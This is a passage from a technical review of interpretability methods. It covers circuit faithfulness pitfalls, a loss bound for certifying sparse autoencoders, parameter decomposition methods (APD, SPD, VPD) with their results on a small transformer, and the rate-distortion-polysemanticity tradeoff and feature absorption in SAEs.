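The sentences about Mary and John show why a task's circuit can poorly describe what the model does on one prompt. Ablating the 256 features that most of these prompts had in common left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each prompt's own top 10% lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.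 The individual circuits were also several times larger than the shared one, which may account for part of the difference in effect.

Low consistency is a problem for a claim about a task, but not for a description of a single input, as long as the description is clearly limited to that input. Low specificity is a problem for both, because the same features would be listed whatever the question was.

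A circuit can also score low because the model performs poorly on the task. Gemma 2 2B answered only 51% of the Boolean logic test questions correctly, and guessing would give 50%. Ablating a circuit could hardly lower that accuracy, so necessity scores were close to zero for all types of units.

### Circuits that fail on variants of their own task

A circuit may also depend on details that a reader would consider irrelevant. Rai and colleagues often found this when they tested circuits on other variants of the same task. They used 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 to test it. They counted a failure only when faithfulness fell by more than they would expect from choosing different test prompts.

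A circuit found for one position in the prompt could be much less faithful at another. In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The further apart two objects were in the list, the fewer edges their circuits shared.

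A faithful circuit can also combine two separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using an equal mix of addition problems and box questions. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition, the same as a circuit found on addition alone, and 0.70 on box questions, higher than the 0.60 of a circuit found on those alone. But each single-task circuit did badly on the other task. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit, 28% from both, and 2% from neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its high scores might look for one mechanism to explain all its edges.

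Rai and colleagues therefore suggest grouping prompts by their attribution scores and finding a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs of variants that failed in both directions, this method placed the two variants in different groups. In four of the seven pairs, the groups' circuits were clearly faithful to different variants, while random groups separated the variants in two of the seven. For variants that worked in at least one direction, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

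Describing each prompt separately avoids mixing mechanisms from different prompts, but a description may not hold for variations of its prompt. Researchers can test this by rewording the prompt, reordering its parts or changing its names, and then measuring the faithfulness of the same features again. If the score falls sharply, the description applies only to the original wording.

### Certifying an SAE

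The tests so far concern one circuit, but it also matters whether the SAE itself preserves what the model does. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a mathematical guarantee for this. They replace the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction, without the error term, and run the remaining layers as usual. They then measure the average loss, which is the number of bits the model needs to predict each next token. With a chosen level of confidence, the original model's loss on new text satisfies

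loss of the model ≤ loss with the SAE + reconstruction gap + Δ × mismatch + sampling margin

The loss with the SAE is computed using only features that were active on an earlier set of texts. The reconstruction gap is the average absolute difference between the loss with the original activation and the loss with the full SAE. The mismatch is the share of new texts that need a feature that was not active on the earlier texts. Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B. The sampling margin allows for the limited number of test texts. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's predictions equally with a uniform guess over all tokens, which keeps the loss finite.

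At layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, with 10,000 test texts, the four terms of the guarantee are 6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.749 = 7.919 bits. The guarantee is informative because this total is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing every token with equal probability.

| Layer | Same most likely token as the model | Loss with the SAE | Bound with unlimited test data | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.7 bits | 26.3 bits | No |
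| 16 | 18.1% | 10.7 bits | 17.0 bits | No |
| 20 | 36.2% | 8.7 bits | 12.5 bits | Yes |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.2 bits | 7.2 bits | Yes |

The original model's loss was 5.3 bits, so the reconstruction at layer 4 destroyed most of its ability to predict text. This is partly because later layers amplify early errors, but the early reconstructions were also worse when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared all layers over the same short distance. In GPT-2 Small, the layer made much less difference. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal applied the same TopK rule to every SAE, including any trained with a different rule, which may have made some reconstructions worse than necessary.

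The guarantee sets a low standard, since layer 20 passes even though the SAE changes the most likely token in almost two thirds of cases. The guarantee also covers only the average loss, not the causes of any prediction, so an SAE that passes may still give a misleading account of a single prompt. It is mainly useful for ruling out poor SAEs before anyone builds descriptions with them. For a given prompt, a simpler check is to remove the error term and see whether the model's answer changes.

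### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Random circuits of the same size are nearly as faithful | The description has not identified anything special |
| Ablating an unrelated task's circuit does as much damage | The circuit consists mainly of general-purpose parts |
| The output barely changes even with everything ablated | Parts outside the test produce most of the behaviour, and the faithfulness ratio is unreliable |
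| Faithfulness is above 1 | The circuit leaves out features that oppose the answer |
| Faithfulness is below 0 | The circuit favours the wrong answer more than the fully ablated model does |
| Faithfulness is high, but much of the behaviour survives without the circuit | The circuit probably omits backups, as with an OR gate |
| Ablating the circuit removes the behaviour, but the circuit cannot produce it alone | Other necessary parts are missing, as with an AND gate |
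| Removing a group of features changes nothing, although each one seems necessary | The group's effects cancel out, and a smaller circuit would do |
| The score changes greatly with the replacement value | The circuit leaves out information that some replacements preserve |
| The logit difference matches, but the most likely token does not | The circuit explains a choice between two words but not the full prediction |
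| The score falls sharply without the error terms | Unlabelled vectors carry much of the explanation |
| A slightly higher target requires a much larger circuit | Many small effects remain outside the circuit, and size comparisons depend on the target |
| The average score is good, but scores on single prompts vary widely | Errors cancel out, or the circuit combines several mechanisms |
| A different seed or scoring method gives a different circuit | The listed features are only one of several possible accounts |
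| The score falls after a harmless rewording | The description applies only to the original wording |

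## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

SAE and transcoder features leave an error term, and a transcoder also computes its output differently from the MLP it imitates. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid both problems by splitting up the network's own weights. Researchers write the weights as a sum of parameter components and describe an input by the few components the network needs to process it. If the description is right, removing the other components should leave the output unchanged.

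A parameter component describes an operation, whereas a feature describes a value that some operation produced. A network might use many neurons across several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a single direction in the space of all the weights could still hold this fact. Changing the weights along that direction would then affect the network only on inputs where it relies on the fact.

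### Components that span the whole network

The method that Braun and colleagues propose, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, January 2025), puts all the weights into one long vector θ. It then looks for components P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each as long as θ. There are three requirements, and each has its own training loss:

- The components must be faithful, meaning that they sum to the original weights. The loss is the mean squared difference between θ and P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …
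- They must be minimal, so that a few of them reproduce the output on any input. The loss is the difference between the original output and the output with only the k most important components.
- They must be simple. The loss is the sum of |λ|ᵖ over the singular values λ of every matrix in the active components, with p between 0 and 1.

Faithfulness is a stricter requirement here than it is for circuits, because two networks with different weights can behave identically. The singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, so the third loss favours components that use few directions in few layers. Without this loss, treating the whole network as one component would satisfy the other two requirements.

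APD runs the network once and scores each component by multiplying it by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. It then runs the network again with only the k highest-scoring components, though in practice k is an average over a batch of inputs. Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms were known, and it recovered them with small errors. In Elhage and colleagues' model of superposition, for instance, each component corresponded to one input feature.

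### Rank-one parts and learned importance

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) describes three weaknesses that make APD impractical for larger networks. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The results depend heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. The gradient scores are often poor estimates of the effect of ablation. The paper's method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), addresses all three.

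To save memory, SPD splits each weight matrix W separately:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix, called a subcomponent. It turns an activation x into (V · x) U, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For example, if V = (1, 0) and U = (0, 2), the activation (3, 5) becomes 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6). A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. In the language model discussed below, researchers decomposed 28 million weights into 38,912 subcomponents, which take about 121 million numbers to store. The same number of APD components would take about 1.1 trillion.

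SPD also replaces k and the gradient scores with a learned quantity, causal importance. A small network predicts a value g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. A value of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent, fully or partly, without changing the output, and 1 means that it has to stay. To test these predictions during training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

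m = g + (1 − g) × r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

1. the mean squared difference between the weights and the sum of their subcomponents
2. the difference between the original output and the output with every matrix masked
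3. the same difference with only one matrix masked at a time, which is less noisy
4. the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents

The second and third losses raise g wherever random removal changes the output, and the fourth lowers it everywhere else. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones that APD could hardly decompose. However, SPD splits a mechanism that spans several layers into several subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

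*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapts SPD to transformers. In the original version, the network that predicts a subcomponent's importance takes only the activation at one token as input. If the word "bank" occurs twice in a sentence, a subcomponent could get the same importance at both occurrences even if only one affects the answer. Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer so that the prediction could also depend on the other tokens.

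Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, which state that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two of these in the first MLP greatly reduced the probability of the right sport for one athlete and had little effect on the other. But when the data exercise so little of the model, training can make the unused subcomponents perform computations that the original network never did. They tried to prevent this by masking random subsets of the layers. They also point out that their evidence comes mostly from ablations, since nobody knows the true mechanisms of even a small transformer.

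### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

Random masks were too weak a test for language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a decomposition was trained with random masks alone, a deliberate search could still find masks that did much more damage. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds this search to the training. It requires that removing any combination of the unneeded subcomponents, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged.

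This is stricter than removing them all at once. Suppose part A raises the logit of "are" by 3 on some prompt, and part B lowers it by 3.

| Strength of A | Strength of B | Change in the logit of "are" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | +3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

Removing both parts together changes nothing, so an ordinary ablation test could classify both as unneeded. VPD classifies both as needed, because removing either one alone changes the output. This can make a description longer. For example, VPD's rule would keep both of the constants that cancel out in Niels and Iván's circuit.

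Bushnaq and colleagues justify the stricter rule with an extreme case. A decomposition could have a separate component for each training input, which produces the right output on that input and has an importance of 0 on all others, plus one component that makes the total equal the original weights. Each input would then need only one component, but the components would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. This decomposition would pass a test that removes all the unneeded components at once, but fail one that leaves some of them in, because the components for other inputs would disrupt the output.

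The rule also lets researchers combine descriptions. If one set of components explains the first prompt and another explains the second, a network with both sets should still give the right output on both prompts. Without the rule, the components for the second prompt could interfere with the output on the first.

Testing every combination is impossible, so VPD looks for damaging ones by gradient ascent. It adjusts the values of r step by step in the direction that most increases the difference from the original output. The importance g still sets the lower limit of each mask, so the search can only weaken subcomponents that the decomposition treats as at least partly removable. The full loss is

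0.5 × error under adversarial masks + 0.5 × error under random masks + β₁ × (sum of gᵖ) + β₂ × (frequency penalty) + β₃ × (size of the remainder)

The remainder is the difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. Adding it to that sum gives exactly the original matrix, but its importance is always 0, so the network must also work without it.

The frequency penalty fixes a different weakness of SPD, which could combine two unrelated mechanisms in one subcomponent. Suppose two mechanisms are each needed at 250 of 1,000 token positions, never the same one. A merged subcomponent is needed 500 times, and two separate ones are needed 250 times each, so the sum of g is 500 either way. The frequency penalty for a subcomponent needed s times is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s). This gives 4,484 for the merged subcomponent and 3,986 in total for the two separate ones, so separating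 them lowers the penalty.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer they had trained on The Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not its embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were still alive at the end, with an average importance above one millionth. On average, the model used 205 of these live subcomponents, or 2.1%, at each token position.

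They then removed the remainder and measured how well the subcomponents predicted new text under different masks. The loss in the table is cross-entropy, so lower is better.

| Version of the model | Validation loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
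| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Pretraining compute recovered is the share of the original model's training compute that it took to reach a given loss. The original model trained for 100,000 steps, so 8.0% corresponds to its performance after about 8,000 steps. The measure is demanding because the loss falls quickly at first and very slowly later. A rise of only 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to losing the last 17.6% of training.

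The row for importance above 0 matters most for a short description, because it keeps exactly the subcomponents that each position uses, 205 on average. With these, the model performs about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with 10% for an SAE with 16 million features at a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison favours VPD, since it replaces almost the whole model, but it assumes that both original models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

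Adversarial masks gave much worse results. The next table shows how far the predictions moved from the original model's as the search for these masks took more steps. The search had to use the same masks on all 128 texts in a batch.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A uniform guess over all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277 ≈ 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model is worse than a uniform guess. The decomposition had classified every subcomponent that the search weakened as at least partly removable, so these classifications are not reliable under this kind of search.

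Bushnaq and colleagues found better evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting by training versions with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a different count from the one above), whereas for transcoders it grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. SPD had once seemed to split its subcomponents too, but the researchers traced this to a mathematical error, according to the LessWrong post that announced VPD, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

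### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, replaced all four MLPs at once, and measured how much the loss increased. VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active units. The result held when they adjusted the count for the number of layers a unit affects, and when they counted active parameters instead.

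The comparison favoured VPD, however, because VPD was trained to minimise errors in the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each MLP's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's lead disappeared. The best per-layer transcoders increased the loss less than VPD did, but only when tested under the conditions they were trained in.

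| Method | Training conditions | Increase in loss, same conditions | Increase in loss, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | Inputs from the original model | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders | Inputs that include errors from earlier layers | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Per-layer transcoders | One layer replaced at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
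| VPD | Random and adversarial masks | – | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The changed conditions are inputs that include earlier errors in the first row and inputs from the original model in the second. For the third row, the researchers replaced all four layers at once. VPD's range covers all three settings.

A transcoder that accurately learned what its MLP does would perform similarly in each setting. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on the final output learn to compensate for one another's errors, which works only while those errors stay the same. VPD has an advantage in this test because its training already masks random subsets of the matrices, which resembles all three settings. Still, a researcher who wants to ablate parts of a description needs the error to stay similar across many conditions, even if that means a somewhat larger error under fixed ones.

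The researchers tested readability by having a language model pick out the one text that did not activate a given unit. The model did this about as well for VPD subcomponents as for transcoders trained in the usual way, but only when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

VPD has a clearer advantage for attention, which most transcoder graphs treat as fixed. It decomposes the query and key matrices, so each attention score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of query and key subcomponents. The second layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, so there are at most 720 pairs. One pair accounts for much of the layer's attention to recent tokens, across several heads. When the researchers ablated this pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while ablating other query subcomponents changed little. Analyzing each head separately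 would have split this mechanism into several pieces.

### How the model chooses "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importance values for this one prediction, using random and adversarial masks. This left 150 subcomponents across the prompt. They then linked them with gradient scores:

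score = slope of the target's activation × activation of the source × importance of the source

To measure only direct effects, they blocked gradients from passing through any other subcomponent.

The two largest contributions to "her" come from separate paths. One starts at "princess", where two subcomponents in the first MLP respond to words about women, among other things. In the last layer, a value subcomponent reads this information at "princess", and an output subcomponent writes it at "lost". The query and key subcomponents involved are active on almost every token, so the model seems to copy the information as part of its general attention to recent words. When the researchers ablated the output subcomponent from the original model, the model's top prediction changed to "his".

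The other path starts at "lost". Subcomponents in the first MLP that respond to verbs activate two subcomponents in the third MLP, which raise the probability of a pronoun. This path therefore supplies the type of word, while the first path supplies the gender.

The researchers also pruned the graph without random or adversarial masks, requiring only that the remaining subcomponents predict "her". This left six subcomponents, which form almost exactly these two paths. The table shows the probability of "her" with each set.

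| Masks | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Importance values | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

With ordinary masks, both sets give "her" a higher probability than the original model does, partly because the pruning rewarded a high probability rather than one close to 0.586. The six subcomponents even worked on "The lady lost". But they leave out everything that suppresses other continuations, so the prediction collapses when the search selects which of the remaining subcomponents to keep. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the six as sufficient to produce the answer but far from a full account of how the model produces it. The 150 are not a complete account either, since the search still reduced the probability from 0.586 to 0.443.

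For "The prince lost", the same procedure left 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the princess graph at the same positions. The path for female words was missing. Pruning without the search again left six subcomponents, and these predicted "his" even when the researchers ran them on the princess prompt. This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something in the text points to a female one.

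A second case study, on closing angle brackets, shows that testing with importance values as masks can miss necessary subcomponents. On the prompt "< u , v", the original model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating the relevant attention output subcomponents in the second layer reduces this to 0.015. In the pruned graph, removing the same subcomponents leaves the probability at about 1.000 with importance values as masks, but reduces it to 0.021 with adversarial masks, close to the result in the original model.

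### How much robustness to require

A decomposition that survived every possible ablation would not necessarily be better. Suppose 200 circuits are irrelevant to a prompt, but each shifts a logit by 0.1 through interference, half of them upwards and half downwards. Removing them all leaves the logit unchanged because their effects cancel, and random masks typically shift it by about 0.4. But a search that removes only the 100 circuits with a negative effect raises the logit by 10, which multiplies the odds of that token by about 22,000. To survive every ablation, the description would have to list all 200 circuits, although none of them does anything useful on this prompt.

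For this reason, when Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, their search uses the same masks for a whole batch. Masks that exploit random interference on one text are unlikely to do damage on the other 127, while a systematic flaw should show up on many of them. During training they use a version that takes less compute, which gives each position in the batch its own masks and carries them over from one batch to the next.

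They don't know exactly how much robustness is enough, but suggest basing it on the ablations that someone might actually perform. For instance, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter on biology texts. The decomposition then has to predict correctly that the model's output on other texts won't change. It matters less if a combination of ablations that nobody would choose changes the output on a few of those texts.

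This is a reasonable standard for editing a model, but it is harder to apply to oversight because an overseer may not know in advance which ablations or inputs will matter. The collapse between 80 and 160 steps is too large to dismiss as harmless interference without further evidence, because the search had to find masks that worked on many texts at once. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much greater robustness is possible.

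### Which description to shorten

All three methods follow the principle of minimum description length, but they apply it to the weights. VPD gives a short description of the weights that matter on an input, whereas SAEs give a short description of the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues say that neither is quite the right target, and that they ultimately want a short description of the computation itself, including what happens at each nonlinear step. Their graphs do not provide this, because each link summarises an interaction in a single number and nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

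The frequency penalty is one attempt to get closer. The reasoning is that a frequently used subcomponent has to be stored more precisely, because its rounding error affects the output each time it is used. If the output error is proportional to the rounding error, a subcomponent used twice as often needs one more bit per number to keep the total error constant. If it is proportional to the square of the rounding error, half a bit is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the penalty largely because it worked in practice, and they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

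Naming 205 subcomponents out of 9,972 takes about 205 × 13.3 ≈ 2,720 bits per token position for someone who has the full dictionary. Someone without it would also need the subcomponents themselves, which contain at least 315,000 numbers. When Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into larger components, they count both costs:

cost of a component = times needed × (log₂ of the number of components + α × number of subcomponents in it)

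The first term in the brackets represents the effort of naming the component, and the second the effort of examining its contents. The researchers choose α to set the balance between them. Raising α favours many small components, which are easier to study, over a few large ones, which are quick to name. They did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents were already readable on their own.

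In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared grouping subcomponents by how often they are needed together with other ways of grouping them. This method recovered the right groups almost perfectly on small networks with known mechanisms, and on the 67-million-parameter model it did better than two alternatives based on gradients and weights. The report has not been peer reviewed and is hosted by Goodfire, the company where several of VPD's developers work.

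### Objections to the method

A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that the approach relies on each component affecting only a small share of tokens, so it might miss mechanisms that are in constant use, possibly including planning or deception. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find such mechanisms, such as the query and key subcomponents for recent tokens, which are needed almost everywhere, but conceded that it would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all were active at every position. A component's importance measures only whether the network needs it, so nothing in training favors keeping two components separate if both are always needed.

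Another concern is the network that predicts causal importance, which determines which subcomponents appear in a description and which nobody has interpreted. In VPD it is an eight-layer transformer that reads the activations before all 24 matrices. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that, if training rewarded this, the network could achieve almost perfect results with its own values as masks without capturing more of the original computation. The random and adversarial masks limit this problem, but the results after 160 steps show that they don't prevent every error.

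VPD also gives different subcomponents when retrained with a new random seed. Researchers compared each subcomponent's direction with its closest match in another run, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read. Transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.44 (per-layer) and 0.35 (cross-layer), while those trained in the usual way scored 0.81 and 0.61. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, readers can't treat the 150 subcomponents behind "her" as the only correct list.

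Editing the model tests more directly whether a subcomponent does what its label describes. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons and changed the direction it writes, so that the model completed them with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked with limited effects on other text, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case. In a hackathon project, *Fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, results improved when the author trained just the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. Both results suggest that some labels are accurate enough to guide an edit, but neither tests a typical subcomponent.

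Scale is the main practical limit. The announcement describes the approach as more or less ready for models people care about, but the evidence for whole language models comes from this 67-million-parameter model and a smaller one trained on simple stories. Larger models will probably need a larger network to predict importance, and deeper ones may need more search steps during training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest reducing the work by decomposing a model on only a narrow set of texts. That would suit someone who wants to explain a few prompts, but it would bring back the problem Christensen and Smith found with their two sentences, where unused subcomponents could take on computation the original model never performed.

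## How far a description can be shortened before it misleads

Researchers can shorten the description of a prompt by listing fewer features from the same dictionary, or by training a dictionary that needs fewer active features. If they list too few, the missing effects should lower the faithfulness score. Training the dictionary to use fewer features is riskier, because the features can change meaning while the reconstruction stays accurate.

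### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe a dictionary with three numbers, each of which should be low. The rate R is the average number of active features, or L0. The distortion D is the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. The polysemanticity P measures how far the features are from the true concepts:

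P = average over features of (1 − the largest squared cosine between the feature and any true concept)

A feature that points exactly along one concept adds 0 to this average. A feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of 0.5 with each, so it adds 0.5. Calculating P requires knowing the true concepts, which is only possible with artificial data.

Mencattini and colleagues prove that tightening the limit on one of these numbers can never improve the best achievable value of another. For example, consider the lowest rate among all SAEs whose distortion and polysemanticity stay below certain limits. A stricter limit on polysemanticity can rule out some SAEs but adds none, so the lowest rate can only rise or stay the same. The proof requires no assumptions about the concepts, but it doesn't establish how much a stricter limit worsens the best value, if at all.

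To calculate the cost, they assume that the concepts are perpendicular directions of length one, that each concept is either fully present or absent, and that each feature is a sum of concepts with weights of 0 or 1. For a monosemantic dictionary that never reports an absent concept, this gives an exact law:

R + D = expected number of concepts present

Each concept in the activation either has an active feature, which adds 1 to the rate, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the squared error.

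For example, suppose 50% of activations contain the concept "past tense", 30% contain "number" and 20% contain "price". The expected number of concepts per activation is 1.0. With features for only the first two, the rate is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the distortion is 0.2. Adding a feature for "price" lowers the distortion by 0.2 and raises the rate by the same amount.

A polysemantic dictionary can do better than this law allows. Suppose a price always appears with a number, with 20% of activations containing both and another 10% containing a number without a price. One merged feature that writes both directions can then replace two active features.

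| Features in the dictionary | Rate | Distortion | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Past tense; number | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Past tense; number; price | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Past tense; number and price merged | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Past tense; number without a price; number and price merged | 0.8 | 0 | 0.17 |

With two features, merging lowers both the rate and the distortion. A monosemantic dictionary with a distortion of 0.1 would need a rate of at least 0.9 instead of 0.7. With three features, the merged dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly and still has a lower rate than the monosemantic one. Anyone who judged these dictionaries by L0 and reconstruction error alone would choose a polysemantic one.

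When there is room for only two features, merging two concepts lowers the error if they occur together more often than the concept that already had a feature occurs without the other. Here, they occur together in 20% of cases, and that concept occurs without the other in 10%. How often the concepts occur matters more than whether they are correlated. Two independent concepts each present in 80% of cases occur together in 64%, and each occurs without the other in 16%, so merging them lowers the error. Two concepts each present in 10% of cases and occurring together in 4% are positively correlated, but merging them raises the error because each occurs without the other in 6%.

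Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising the rate or the distortion requires different training data, not a different architecture. They have shown this only for their simplified model. In a real model, superposition would prevent the concepts from all being perpendicular, and concepts also vary in strength. Their experiment with trained SAEs went somewhat beyond the simplified model's assumptions by putting 20 concepts into six dimensions, and rate, distortion and polysemanticity still traded off against one another. But nobody knows how much making features monosemantic would raise the rate or the distortion in a language model.

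### Testing interpretability scores on real SAEs

P can't be measured in a real model, so researchers use other scores instead. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine of them on public SAEs for Google's Gemma. They compared pairs in which one SAE had no more active features and no more error than the other. According to their theory, that SAE should tend to be more polysemantic. The table shows how often four of the scores ranked it as less polysemantic. Random scores would do so 50% of the time.

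| Score | TopK SAEs | ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretability | 89% | 99% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Detecting a concept with few features | 35% | 71% |

No widely used score clearly passed. In automatic interpretability, a language model labels a feature and then uses the label to predict where the feature is active. This method did worst on both types of SAE, although it is by far the most expensive.

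This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because the theorem concerns the most monosemantic SAE possible within each set of limits, and nobody had trained these SAEs to be monosemantic. An SAE with more active features and a larger error may just be worse, and an accurate score could then rate it as more polysemantic. Still, the audit and the earlier finding that a partly random SAE scored almost as well as a trained one together give reason not to treat a good label score as proof that a feature stands for one concept.

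### Feature absorption

The last dictionary in the table of number and price features shows how a feature's label can mislead. Its second feature is active only on numbers, so a researcher might label it "number". But it is inactive on the two thirds of numbers that are prices, because the merged feature is active instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. It can occur whenever one concept implies another.

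Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption with four perpendicular concepts and an SAE with four features, one for each concept. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. They then changed the data so that one concept, present 5% of the time, occurred only together with another that was present 25% of the time. With correct features, these two concepts have an L0 of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The SAE instead learned one feature for the common concept without the rare one (20%) and another for both together (5%), which reconstructs the data equally well with an L0 of 0.25. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setup, so longer training would not remove it.

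One SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B seems to detect words starting with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for the word "short" is active instead. The "short" feature points only slightly in the first-letter direction, about a fifth as much as the "starts with S" feature does. But it is about five times as strong on this word, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction. When the model was asked for the first letter of "short", ablating this feature had by far the largest effect of any feature. After the first-letter direction was removed from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

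A short description of this prompt would therefore list "short" and omit "starts with S". A reader might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use any general representation of first letters here. The description would still pass a faithfulness test, because the "short" feature does supply the information. To detect the problem, a researcher can train a linear probe for the concept they expected to find, remove the probe's direction from each listed feature, and repeat the ablation.

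Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE sometimes helped but didn't solve the problem. In SAEs with a low L0, first-letter features tended to be right when active but to miss many words. In those with a high L0, they tended to catch more of the words but also to be active on wrong ones.

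### Allowing too few active features

Absorption can happen even when the SAE is allowed enough active features, but allowing too few causes a different kind of mixing. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data in which 11 concepts were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the concepts exactly. With an L0 of 5, it mixed correlated concepts in every feature. With an L0 of 18, it learned some meaningless mixtures, but many features were still correct. In a smaller example where the correct L0 was 2, even an L0 of 1.8 caused mixing.

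An example with two perpendicular concepts, A and B, shows the cause. Suppose A occurs alone half of the time and together with B the other half, but the SAE can use only one feature. If the feature points exactly along A, the reconstruction misses B whenever it is present, and the average squared error is 0.5. Turning the feature 32 degrees towards B reduces the error to its minimum of 0.19. The feature then includes some of B even on inputs that contain only A, but a researcher would probably still label it "A".

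Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model, but one small model allows a partial check. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight strongest are active at each token, so every MLP output is a sum of eight known vectors. They trained SAEs and transcoders with 8,192 features on one MLP and compared each neuron's output vector with the closest feature. The table gives the average cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

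| Active features allowed | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
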